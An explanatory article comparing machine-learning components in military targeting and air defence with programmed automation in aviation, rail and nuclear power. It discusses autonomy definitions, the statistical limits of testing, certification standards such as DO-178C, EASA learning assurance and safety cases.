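# Machine learning in safety-critical military and other sensitive functions, compared with automation in aviation and rail

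## Safety-critical functions and what it means to delegate one to machine learning

A safety-critical function is a task whose failure or incorrect performance can directly cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. Examples include keeping two trains apart, holding an airliner on its approach to a runway, shutting down an overheating reactor, and telling an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft on a radar screen. Aviation and rail have relied on machines for such tasks for decades, and almost all of those machines follow rules written by engineers. Armed forces and other public bodies are now giving some of these tasks to machine learning, a way of making software in which a computer fits the software's behaviour to data.

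In the United States, the change has reached official doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The revised principles contrast today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person starts each action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true, because the first describes future systems and the second describes current ones. But nobody can judge them without defining what it means for a machine to "select" a target and what a person must do to count as being in the loop.

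### Harm, origin of the behaviour, and the person's part

When people discuss "autonomous" or "AI" systems, they often conflate three things that can vary independently: how much harm a failure does, whether an engineer programmed the behaviour or a computer learned it, and how much a person still decides.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. Malfunction includes doing the wrong thing as well as doing nothing. A ship's air-defence gun can fail to stop a missile, and it can also fire on a friendly helicopter. A crew that makes the gun quicker to shoot reduces the first risk but increases the second. Weapons, unlike trains, also kill when they work as intended, so safety engineers try to prevent unintended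 engagements, meaning the use of force against persons or objects that the commander did not mean to attack.

A person may do all of a task, part of it or none of it. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. A task is delegated when the system's output takes effect unless a person steps in, or when a person approves the output without really checking it. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop an action.

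Whether a function uses machine learning, how much harm its failure could cause, and whether it acts without human approval are separate questions. A junk-mail filter uses machine learning and is nearly harmless. The circuits that shut down a reactor guard against enormous harm and act without waiting for anyone, but they ordinarily contain no machine learning. The March 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives each application two separate levels. The AI level reflects how authority is divided between person and machine, and the assurance level (the aviation form of an integrity level, a grade of rigour) reflects how critical the application is.

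### How a learned component gets its behaviour

Train protection, the equipment that brakes a train when its driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal, is a good example of programmed behaviour. Suppose the brakes guarantee a deceleration a, and the train may travel no further than a distance d. Its speed v must satisfy v² ≤ 2ad. With a = 0.7 m/s² and d = 1,000 m, the limit is about 37 m/s, or 135 km/h, and above that the equipment brakes. Real systems add allowances for gradient, wet rails and the delay before the brakes take effect, but one engineer wrote each allowance and another can check it. The rule covers every combination of speed and distance, and a reader can work out from it what the equipment will do in each case.

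Nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a runway in a camera image. Developers therefore collect many images on which people have marked the runway, and take a very flexible mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. Call it f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ stands for all the parameters together. In supervised learning, as EASA describes it, a cost function measures how far the model's output lies from the marked answer, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve accuracy. Over N examples, the quantity it typically drives down is the average error:

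(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the marked answer for image xᵢ, and L is the penalty for missing it. The computer nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the step thousands or millions of times. (Reinforcement learning, another common method, replaces the marked answers with rewards that a system earns by trial and error.)

Training minimizes an average error over the collected examples only. The fitted function often does well on other images too, as developers hope, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Because the error is an average, a rare, deadly mistake can count for less than a common, trivial one unless someone deliberately gives it more weight. This is why the National Academies' committee faults current learned components for relying on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

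Training produces a file of numbers. The program that runs them is short and could recognise tanks or tumours equally well with different numbers, so an engineer learns almost nothing about the model's behaviour by reading it. Reading the numbers is not much more help. Parameter 4,711,302 might be 0.0317; it matches no requirement, and changing it would slightly alter the response to a great many images. The engineer can run the model on any one image and see exactly what it does, but she has no statement that covers all images in the way that the braking condition v² ≤ 2ad covers all speeds. She cannot test every image either, because a grey picture only 100 pixels square, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,000 possible versions.

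Large programmed systems also surprise their developers, and researchers have some tools for looking inside learned ones. EASA treats the opacity of learned models as a matter of degree, which makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. Developers usually freeze a learned system's parameters before it enters service, so it does not keep learning in use.

Traditional and learned components differ more sharply in how they are specified. A traditional component has a written description of what it should do, while the National Academies describe a learned component's specification as a set of training examples. EASA (2026), in a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, says that engineers normally derive requirements for the parts of a system from requirements for the whole, and that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way. An inspector has no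 complete written specification against which to check the runway detector.

### Programmed machines in controlled settings

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing its surroundings, building some understanding of them, deciding and acting. In their example of the first two steps, a barometer senses air pressure and a computer derives altitude from it, a calculation engineers can program. Conventional autopilots and metros depend on similar quantities, such as height, speed and position along a track, and ordinary rules are enough for the decisions that follow.

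They suffice partly because people have adapted the surroundings to them. On London's Docklands Light Railway, where trains run with an attendant but no driver, physical barriers control access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. McDermid and colleagues credit such systems with good safety records. They contrast them with newer systems, such as self-driving cars, that must cope with complex, changing and only partly observable surroundings, and whose goals nobody has fully defined. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, but developers of a self-driving car have to build those details into the machine, often by using machine learning.

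The record of autopilots, train protection and driverless metros comes mostly from programmed behaviour in controlled settings. A target recogniser used over a battlefield has learned its behaviour, works in an uncontrolled setting, and faces an enemy trying to fool it. Anyone who uses the record of metros to reassure or alarm people about weapons needs to explain which of these differences matters.

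Mixed cases help to separate the effects of machine learning from those of an open environment. A ship's automatic gun works in the open but is conventionally programmed, so its errors are not evidence against machine learning. A learned model that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, one of the uses that EASA examines, works indoors on a narrow task. Some designs for driverless trains on ordinary open lines use a learned component to look for obstacles and conventional logic to decide whether to brake.

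### Three scales for the human role

Railways classify automation by grade, from GoA 0 to GoA 4. At GoA 0, a driver runs the train on sight, with no automatic equipment to stop it. At GoA 1, a driver runs the train, but a train protection system can apply the brakes. At GoA 2, the system drives the train between stations and stops it at each one, while a driver in the cab watches the track, operates the doors and takes over when something goes wrong. At GoA 3, there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board. At GoA 4, called unattended operation, the train needs no staff on board.

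EASA sets its AI levels by how much authority the machine has to make decisions. At Level 1, the machine provides information (1A) or helps to choose a course of action (1B), and the person takes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the machine can choose and carry out actions itself, while the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the machine has full authority, either with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or with nobody supervising (3B). The agency's 2026 table also includes a Level 0, for automated analysis with no link to a decision. Detailed guidance for Level 3 is still a proposal, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June.

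For weapons, the usual reference is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which also sets out an approval procedure. The first version, from 2012, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The January 2023 revision keeps the substance. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise candidates and steer itself to the chosen one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people routinely conflate these categories.

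The directive's wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, formerly called the Secretary of Defense, 90 days from 5 June to update it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote a week later to warn of the risks of revising it quickly. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public text.

The levels of these scales do not correspond to one another. The rail grades depend on how many jobs are left to staff on the train, EASA's levels on who decides, and the US definitions on a single act, the selection of the target. A metro at GoA 4 still has people in a control room who can stop it, so it would be closer to EASA's level 3A than to 3B if its automation counted as AI. Only EASA's scale is specific to AI. The US definition of an autonomous weapon does not require machine learning, and some weapons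 that meet it are more than forty years old.

### Hard cases

A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Once a soldier has armed it, nobody chooses the victim, so on a literal reading of the definition it selects and engages targets without further intervention. The US directive avoids that result by excluding mines. One could also say that a mine selects nothing, because it does not compare anything with a description of a target, but then the definition covers a fairly discriminating weapon and excludes a wholly undiscriminating one. A mine is also predictable without being safe, because knowing exactly what sets it off does not protect a child who steps on it.

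A homing missile is a semi-autonomous weapon when an officer picks the target ship and the missile steers itself there. The classification is less clear if the missile locks on only after launch, when its seeker switches on near the target and homes in on whatever it detects. Under the directive, such a missile is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends on how crowded the sea is as well as on the hardware.

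The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, using programmed criteria such as speed and course. In that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the crew set it to wait for a command to fire, it is semi-autonomous. A driverless metro has no equivalent setting in normal service. Its operator has delegated all the driving to programmed rules, and the trains run behind barriers.

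A model that ranks targets but does not fire on them is formally decision support, the category to which the US military assigns its Maven targeting system. An officer who has the time, evidence and freedom to reject a target makes the decision. If the same officer has only a few seconds per target and cannot see the evidence, the decision has been delegated to the model, even though the software is the same. The US weapon definitions do not distinguish between these cases, because a person has formally selected each target in both.

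The table sorts typical functions by the same distinctions; individual installations differ.

| Sector | Function | Possible harm | Behaviour | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Autopilot holding height and course | Loss of the aircraft if the crew misses an error | Programmed | Crew sets the values and can disconnect |
| Aviation | Camera-based landing guidance (under study) | Crash on landing | Learned | Pilot chooses whether to follow it |
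| Rail | Train protection | Collision or derailment | Programmed | Nothing at the moment of braking |
| Rail | Unattended metro | Collision, or a passenger caught in the doors | Programmed | Control-room staff can stop trains |
| Rail | Obstacle detection on open lines (in trials) | Train strikes a person or vehicle | Learned | Varies; no one on board at GoA 4 |
| Defence | Homing missile | Attack on the wrong ship | Mostly programmed | Operator selects the target before launch |
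| Defence | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Missile gets through, or a friendly aircraft is lost | Programmed | Crew switches it on and can stop it |
| Defence | Ranked target list | Strike on the wrong people | Learned | Officer approves, with more or less scrutiny |
| Nuclear power | Automatic reactor shutdown | Core damage, release of radiation | Programmed or hard-wired | Nothing at the moment of shutdown |
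| Nuclear power | Forecast of equipment wear | A missed fault | Learned | Engineers choose what to inspect |

In the civil rows, learned components either advise people or are still in trials. In aviation this is partly due to policy, because EASA's 2024 paper excluded them from the most critical functions for the time being.

Delegating more to machine learning raises several concerns. Testing may not be able to show that a learned component is safe enough. In use, the component may meet conditions that were missing from its training data, either by chance or because an enemy created them. A failing train can usually stop, but an aircraft or a missile-warning network may have no comparably safe state. Supervisors may accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias), and what was meant as advice may in effect become the decision. General-purpose models, such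 as language models, do too many things for anyone to list in advance. In nuclear command, one false alarm could cause irreparable harm. Another concern is who answers for any harm, and who had the power to refuse the system beforehand.

One argument for delegation, made in EASA's 2026 paper, is that some AI applications have demonstrable safety benefits, including some that conventional methods could not achieve. The Pentagon's revised doctrine, as reported by Bloomberg, cites speed and rivals' progress, which "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but concedes that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

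## How safe is safe enough, and whether it can be shown

No machine is perfectly safe, so engineers work with a tolerable level of risk. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk falls below the level that society accepts. That level depends on how the system is used. People accept more risk from an aircraft on military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers. Before an army or a railway delegates a safety-critical function to a machine, somebody has to set the level and then show that the system meets it.

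### Absolute and relative standards

An absolute standard sets a maximum failure rate regardless of how well anyone does the job today. The best-known is in civil aviation, where each catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Regulators derived this limit by rough arithmetic. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of those. That left one accident per ten million hours for all systems together, which regulators divided among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures.

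A target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is reasonable given the number of aircraft in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure in 30 years from just one of its many critical systems.

Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. A failure that slightly adds to the crew's workload counts as minor, and its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Aviation grades rigour by design assurance level, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). Rail uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Train protection is at SIL 4, as is interlocking, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. The tolerable rate at SIL 4 is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and Littlewood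 and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹².

A relative standard compares the new system with whatever does the job now. French railways have long required a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where such a standard makes sense, because human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk in many cases. In debates about cars and weapons, the standard is usually "at least as good as a person".

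Matching the safety of the people a machine replaces is a low bar in some jobs and a very high one in others. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, so a machine that replaced the crew would have to match a record that is almost too good to measure. Driving is more dangerous, but the comparison still requires a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than American drivers do.

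### Arkin's argument, and the trouble with using people as the bar

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known relative argument for autonomous weapons in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He claimed that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that they would fight perfectly.

Arkin started from how soldiers behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. A robot, he argued, feels no fear or anger, has no life to protect, and can hold its fire until it is sure. He said it can also combine data from more sensors than a person can and, unlike people under stress, need not make confusing information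 fit what it already expects. He also proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any lethal action forbidden by the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

The survey is evidence about soldiers, not about how well machines can identify objects. A robot without anger can still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle. Arkin's argument therefore holds only if machines learn to tell fighters from civilians. He accepts this, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet that standard.

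Critics also object to using "a person" as the standard. A machine could outperform a frightened conscript at a checkpoint but do far worse than a targeting team with a lawyer and several hours to decide. Armies rarely know how often their own people attack the wrong target, so in many cases there is no baseline for comparison.

Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. If 1,000 soldiers each misjudge one vehicle in a hundred, their mistakes will mostly be scattered, but 1,000 drones running a model that misreads one type of ambulance may all misread it on the same morning. The number of strikes matters too, because an army that halves its error rate per strike but strikes five times as often will hit two and a half times as many wrong targets. A person working alone is often the wrong comparison, because the army could give a person the same sensors and software and let them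 decide.

These objections do not refute the relative standard, but they make it more demanding. Meeting it would require counting total harm across the force, considering the worst day as well as the average one, and comparing the machine with the best practical alternative. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for a learned target recogniser.

### The argument from unprovability

Another argument against delegation does not depend on machines being worse than people. It has three premises:

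1. The function needs a very low failure rate.
2. Testing cannot show a rate that low.
3. For ordinary software, regulators accept evidence of careful development where testing falls short, but that kind of evidence does not fit learned components.

If all three are true, nobody can show that a learned component is safe enough for the function. Concluding that nobody should use it requires a further premise, that makers must show safety in advance. The National Academies' committee accepts this premise and wants to shift from investigating safety after accidents towards having makers demonstrate it before broad use.

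The second premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If that chance is 5%, a tester who sees no failures in n hours can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure. Applying this rule to aviation's limits gives the following test times.

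| Worst effect of failure | Design assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Even with 1,000 units tested at once, the test in the last row would take 342 years, and a single failure in that time would invalidate the result.

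Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

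Butler and Finelli also ruled out extrapolating from the improvement as developers find and fix bugs in testing. They fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the rarest faults take the longest to appear. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

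Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time. This warning applies especially to machine learning, because retraining a model changes all its parameters at once. Unless developers can show that the old results still apply, the count of failure-free hours restarts.

### When testing is enough

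Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely in service but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system handles only one input a day in service, the expected test time for their target falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. But many of the military systems now under discussion resemble it. For example, engineers can test a model that proposes a few dozen targets a day on millions of stored images overnight.

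It makes sense to count such a system's errors per decision, and the same rule applies. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error. That number is realistic, provided the trials are independent and representative and somebody knows the right answer to each.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Three thousand video frames of one truck on one road amount to little more than a single trial. Trials on a desert range are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a city in the rain. In war, people often never find out whether the men in a vehicle were fighters. A shortage of varied cases with trustworthy answers, rather than computing time, now limits the testing of learned systems that run quickly. Breaking the work into scenarios, as the National Academies' committee recommends, makes the results more informative but multiplies the number of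 cases needed. Running 3,000 trials in each of 200 scenarios would take 600,000 trials.

Low accuracy on single images does not by itself rule out a safe system. The National Academies' committee compares the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with critical failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". But the committee is comparing errors per image with failures per hour, and engineers can do a good deal to stop an image error from causing a critical failure.

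Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the example of a camera on a taxiing aircraft that is used to detect "No Entry" signs and alert the pilots if they are about to enter a restricted area. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so a missed alert counts as minor. After allowing for other causes of failure and for how often aircraft meet these signs, the learned component's probability of missing a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. It gets 12 images in which to detect each sign.

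Suppose the system raises the alert when the detector finds a sign in at least 6 of the 12 images. Misses are not independent from image to image, because low sun that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. A team that assumed independence would calculate that the detector could miss a sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target, and would believe the system to be much safer than it was. The team could avoid the assumption by testing whole encounters with signs, and about 15,000 encounters without a miss would be enough.

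### What DO-178C traces

For functions at the higher levels, aviation does not rely on testing for a failure rate. Pai explains that the current guidelines deliberately set no failure probability for software and instead rely on rigorous development to find and correct errors. The main guideline is DO-178C, published in 2011.

Under DO-178C, engineers start from a requirement for the aircraft, for example that the wing spoilers must not deploy on landing until the wheels are on the ground. They turn it into software requirements, then more detailed requirements, then code. They record the links between these stages in both directions, which exposes any requirement that no code fulfils and any code that no requirement calls for. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a compound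 decision can change the outcome on its own. At higher levels, more of these objectives apply, and someone other than the developer must check more of them.

A neural network passes the code-coverage part of this inspection too easily and fails the part that requires tracing to requirements. The program that runs it multiplies numbers, adds them and typically replaces negative results with zero. Processing one image runs every line of that program, and both outcomes of the test for negative numbers, thousands of times, so a tester could reach full code coverage with a single image. The behaviour that matters is determined by the parameters, which engineers cannot trace to requirements. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, note that strong traceability is often hard to achieve even for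 ordinary software.

Defenders of machine learning can fairly reply that process evidence has never proved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for ordinary software either. *Design for Validation* records that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard on which many industries base their own, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels.

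Ordinary aviation software does have a safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim excludes crashes in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, as happened with two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Their software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died. Still, decades of service give regulators some reason to trust the certification process when the requirements are sound. They have no comparable record for learned components, and Pai expects them to ask for both a design assurance level and a numerical target, which is more than they ask of ordinary software.

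### Learning assurance

European regulators have responded to the third premise by trying to develop process evidence that fits machine learning. EASA calls this learning assurance. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for the model, which makes a W. Developers first describe the operating conditions and derive data requirements from them. They collect the data and check that it is complete, correctly labelled and representative. They then train the model, verify it on data they have set aside, install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

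The National Academies' committee proposes a similar scheme with some additions. A separate team should collect the test data so that the developers' blind spots do not carry over into the tests. Developers should require lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm, and each component should output an estimate of its uncertainty and flag inputs unlike its training data. The committee concedes that the flagging rests on the assumption that novel inputs in the tests resemble those the system will meet in use, which nobody can check before deployment.

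Learning assurance is still mostly at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of its concept paper. The industry's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, comes from a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center study by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, still described the standard as forthcoming.

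This process can show that developers worked carefully with suitable data, and they can then estimate how well the model will do on new cases drawn from the same conditions. Even when complete, the process will not produce a figure of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl want a number as well. In their scheme, an authority sets a tolerable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical tool checks the model against them. The tool makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records, for each copy, the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and estimates the chance of an error from the curve's tail.

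On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, the tool's results came within 1% of an exact count. That is useful for moderate targets, but for very low ones the answer depends on the shape of the fitted curve where there are no observations. To extend the result from single inputs to a whole category, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. Limiting the difference to 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence would take more than 10¹⁸ samples.

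### Safety cases and AMLAS

Many industries present the evidence for a system's safety in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this detector is acceptably safe as a pilot's aid at these airports in daylight", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one can be supported with evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to components built with machine learning and calls the result AMLAS.

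AMLAS has six stages. The team defines the component's role and surroundings, then translates the safety requirements of the whole system into requirements for the model. The team then argues that the data, the training and the verification are adequate, and finally that the model will still meet its requirements once it is integrated into the system. AMLAS gives the example of a car that has to recognise road signs. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is more dangerous than most other errors. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, so the requirements have to name the errors that cause harm. A problem found in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one, for instance to collect more images of dirty signs.

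The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and, as published, does not extend to large language models. It organises existing evidence but does not produce new evidence, so if nobody has tested the detector in fog, the argument will have a gap there. The value of the safety case therefore depends on someone wanting to find such gaps.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it left serious hazards unexamined. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Assuming that a system is safe can also lead to a poor safety case for a neural network, which is harder to inspect than an aircraft's pipes and wires.

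### A programmed check around a learned component

Another response to the objection that a learned component can't be proven safe is to have a simpler component check it. The learned component proposes an answer, and a programmed monitor, developed to the full conventional standard, decides whether the system may use it. EASA takes a similar position on software tools, which might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

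In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, Henon (2025) describes a rail prototype presented for the International Union of Railways. A neural network estimates where the free track runs in a camera image. It was trained on only 650 images, generated with a train-simulator game, and is about 90% accurate. A programmed controller then checks the estimate against a second camera. It looks for a rail on each side of the estimated path and tests whether the two are parallel, 1,435 mm apart, and curved no more than real track can be. If they pass, the controller calculates how far the track is clear; otherwise, it reports a distance of zero and the train must stop.

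The network's errors can delay the train but should not endanger it, as long as the controller is correct. The design relies on the assumption that only clear track looks like two parallel rails at that spacing. This seems plausible for a lorry on a crossing, which would hide the rails behind it, but a low object lying between the rails might hide neither rail. Henon presents the prototype as a proof of concept and says the method works best where an answer is easier to check than to find.

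Christensen and colleagues study a stricter version for collision avoidance between aircraft. Engineers had already computed the correct advice for every combination of positions and headings on a fine grid, but the full table is too large for current flight computers. A neural network can compress it, with some errors. The team checked the network against the table at every grid point and, wherever the network was wrong, stored the correct advice in a small extra table that the flight computer checks first. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of the points right, and with the corrections, the combined system matched the full table at every point. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the full table.

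That guarantee covers the grid points, not every value between them. It is possible because a complete table of right answers existed beforehand, and no such table exists for a camera used to find runways or a drone used to find soldiers.

The same difficulty affects Arkin's governor, which is a monitor of this kind. A programmed check can confirm that a target lies inside an approved area, that it is not on a no-strike list, or that an incoming object moves at missile speed. These checks prevent some terrible errors. But applying a rule against attacking civilians requires identifying them, and if the governor relies on the learned recogniser to do that, it will repeat the recogniser's mistakes. Another limitation is that blocking an action protects people only where doing nothing is safe.

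### The levels reached so far

In aviation, Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned components to be compatible with existing methods up to level C for selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, though showing this in a study does not certify a component for service. Above level C, they find that existing methods are insufficient and developers need dedicated ones.

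Written standards for railways have been more restrictive. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska reported in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022) that the standards then in force expressly forbade AI-based software above SIL 1. The software standard at the time was EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. According to Henon, both standards require software to match its detailed specification, and a trained network has no such specification. That requirement alone keeps learned components out of vital functions unless a conventional controller is responsible for safety.

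Haxthausen and colleagues recommended that separation. They concluded that freight trains, metros and trams with learned obstacle detection could become certifiable under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. They ruled out high-speed passenger trains because they knew of no obstacle detection that works reliably above 120 km/h. Part of the difficulty is that a train has to detect an obstacle from at least its stopping distance. At a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², that distance is about 800 metres from 120 km/h and about five kilometres from 300 km/h.

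### Military practice

Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. They attribute this to a conflict between the advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy and the simple, conservative design that protects it from failures of its own equipment. A pilot may be safer overall in a less reliable aircraft that can evade missiles than in a more reliable one that can't.

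Under the main American standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers place each software function in one of five control categories rather than estimating its probability of failure, on the grounds that this probability is hard to determine. In the top category, the software controls dangerous hardware by itself, with no time for anyone to intervene. A lower category covers software that only gives an operator safety-related information, and software in the last category has no effect on safety. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst possible accident to get a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software.

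Software that can kill people by acting alone gets the most rigorous assessment, which includes analysis of the code. Decision-support software gets less, although it could contribute to the same deaths by informing an operator. That is reasonable if the operator really decides. If officers approve a ranked target list without checking it, the function has been misclassified and has received too little scrutiny for the harm it can do.

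Aviation's levels have a similar gap when armies use them, because they measure danger only to the aircraft and those aboard it. Sridhar and colleagues describe a learned system for reconnaissance aircraft that tells military vehicles from civilian ones. They classify it at level D because a failure would have only minor consequences for the aircraft, though they acknowledge that its output may influence tactical decisions. A wrong label could be fatal for the people in the vehicle.

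Britain relies more on safety cases. Under Defence Standard 00-56, contractors must supply a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe for a given use in a given environment. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, adds duties specific to AI, including ethical risk assessment and named senior officers accountable for its responsible use. British practice also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a team that meets a target failure rate must still reduce risk further if it can do so cheaply. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the Ministry's research laboratory, argues that measuring failure rates helps to show that a system meets this requirement. Ashmore finds such measurement possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, and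 warns that teams who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Which military functions need extreme rates

The first premise of the argument from unprovability holds for only some military functions. It clearly holds for the flight controls of a crewed aircraft, which run continuously with lives at stake. It also holds for nuclear weapons. American design criteria from 1968 limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Designers try to meet that limit with physical barriers and switches they can analyse, and the evidence so far would not justify giving the task to a learned component.

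Functions that make many decisions can need very low error rates, even if the risk from each decision seems manageable. Suppose a ship's air-defence system assesses 500 friendly or civilian aircraft a day and wrongly labels one in 1,000 as hostile. It would produce a false target every two days on average. If the error rate were one in a million, a single ship would produce one about every five and a half years, but a navy with 100 such ships would still have one about every three weeks.

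The same system may need only moderate reliability against real missiles. If a missile will otherwise hit the ship, a defence that stops nine out of ten is well worth having. One function can therefore have two requirements, a strict limit on attacking the wrong object and a looser limit on missing a real missile. A single accuracy figure does not show whether the system meets either requirement.

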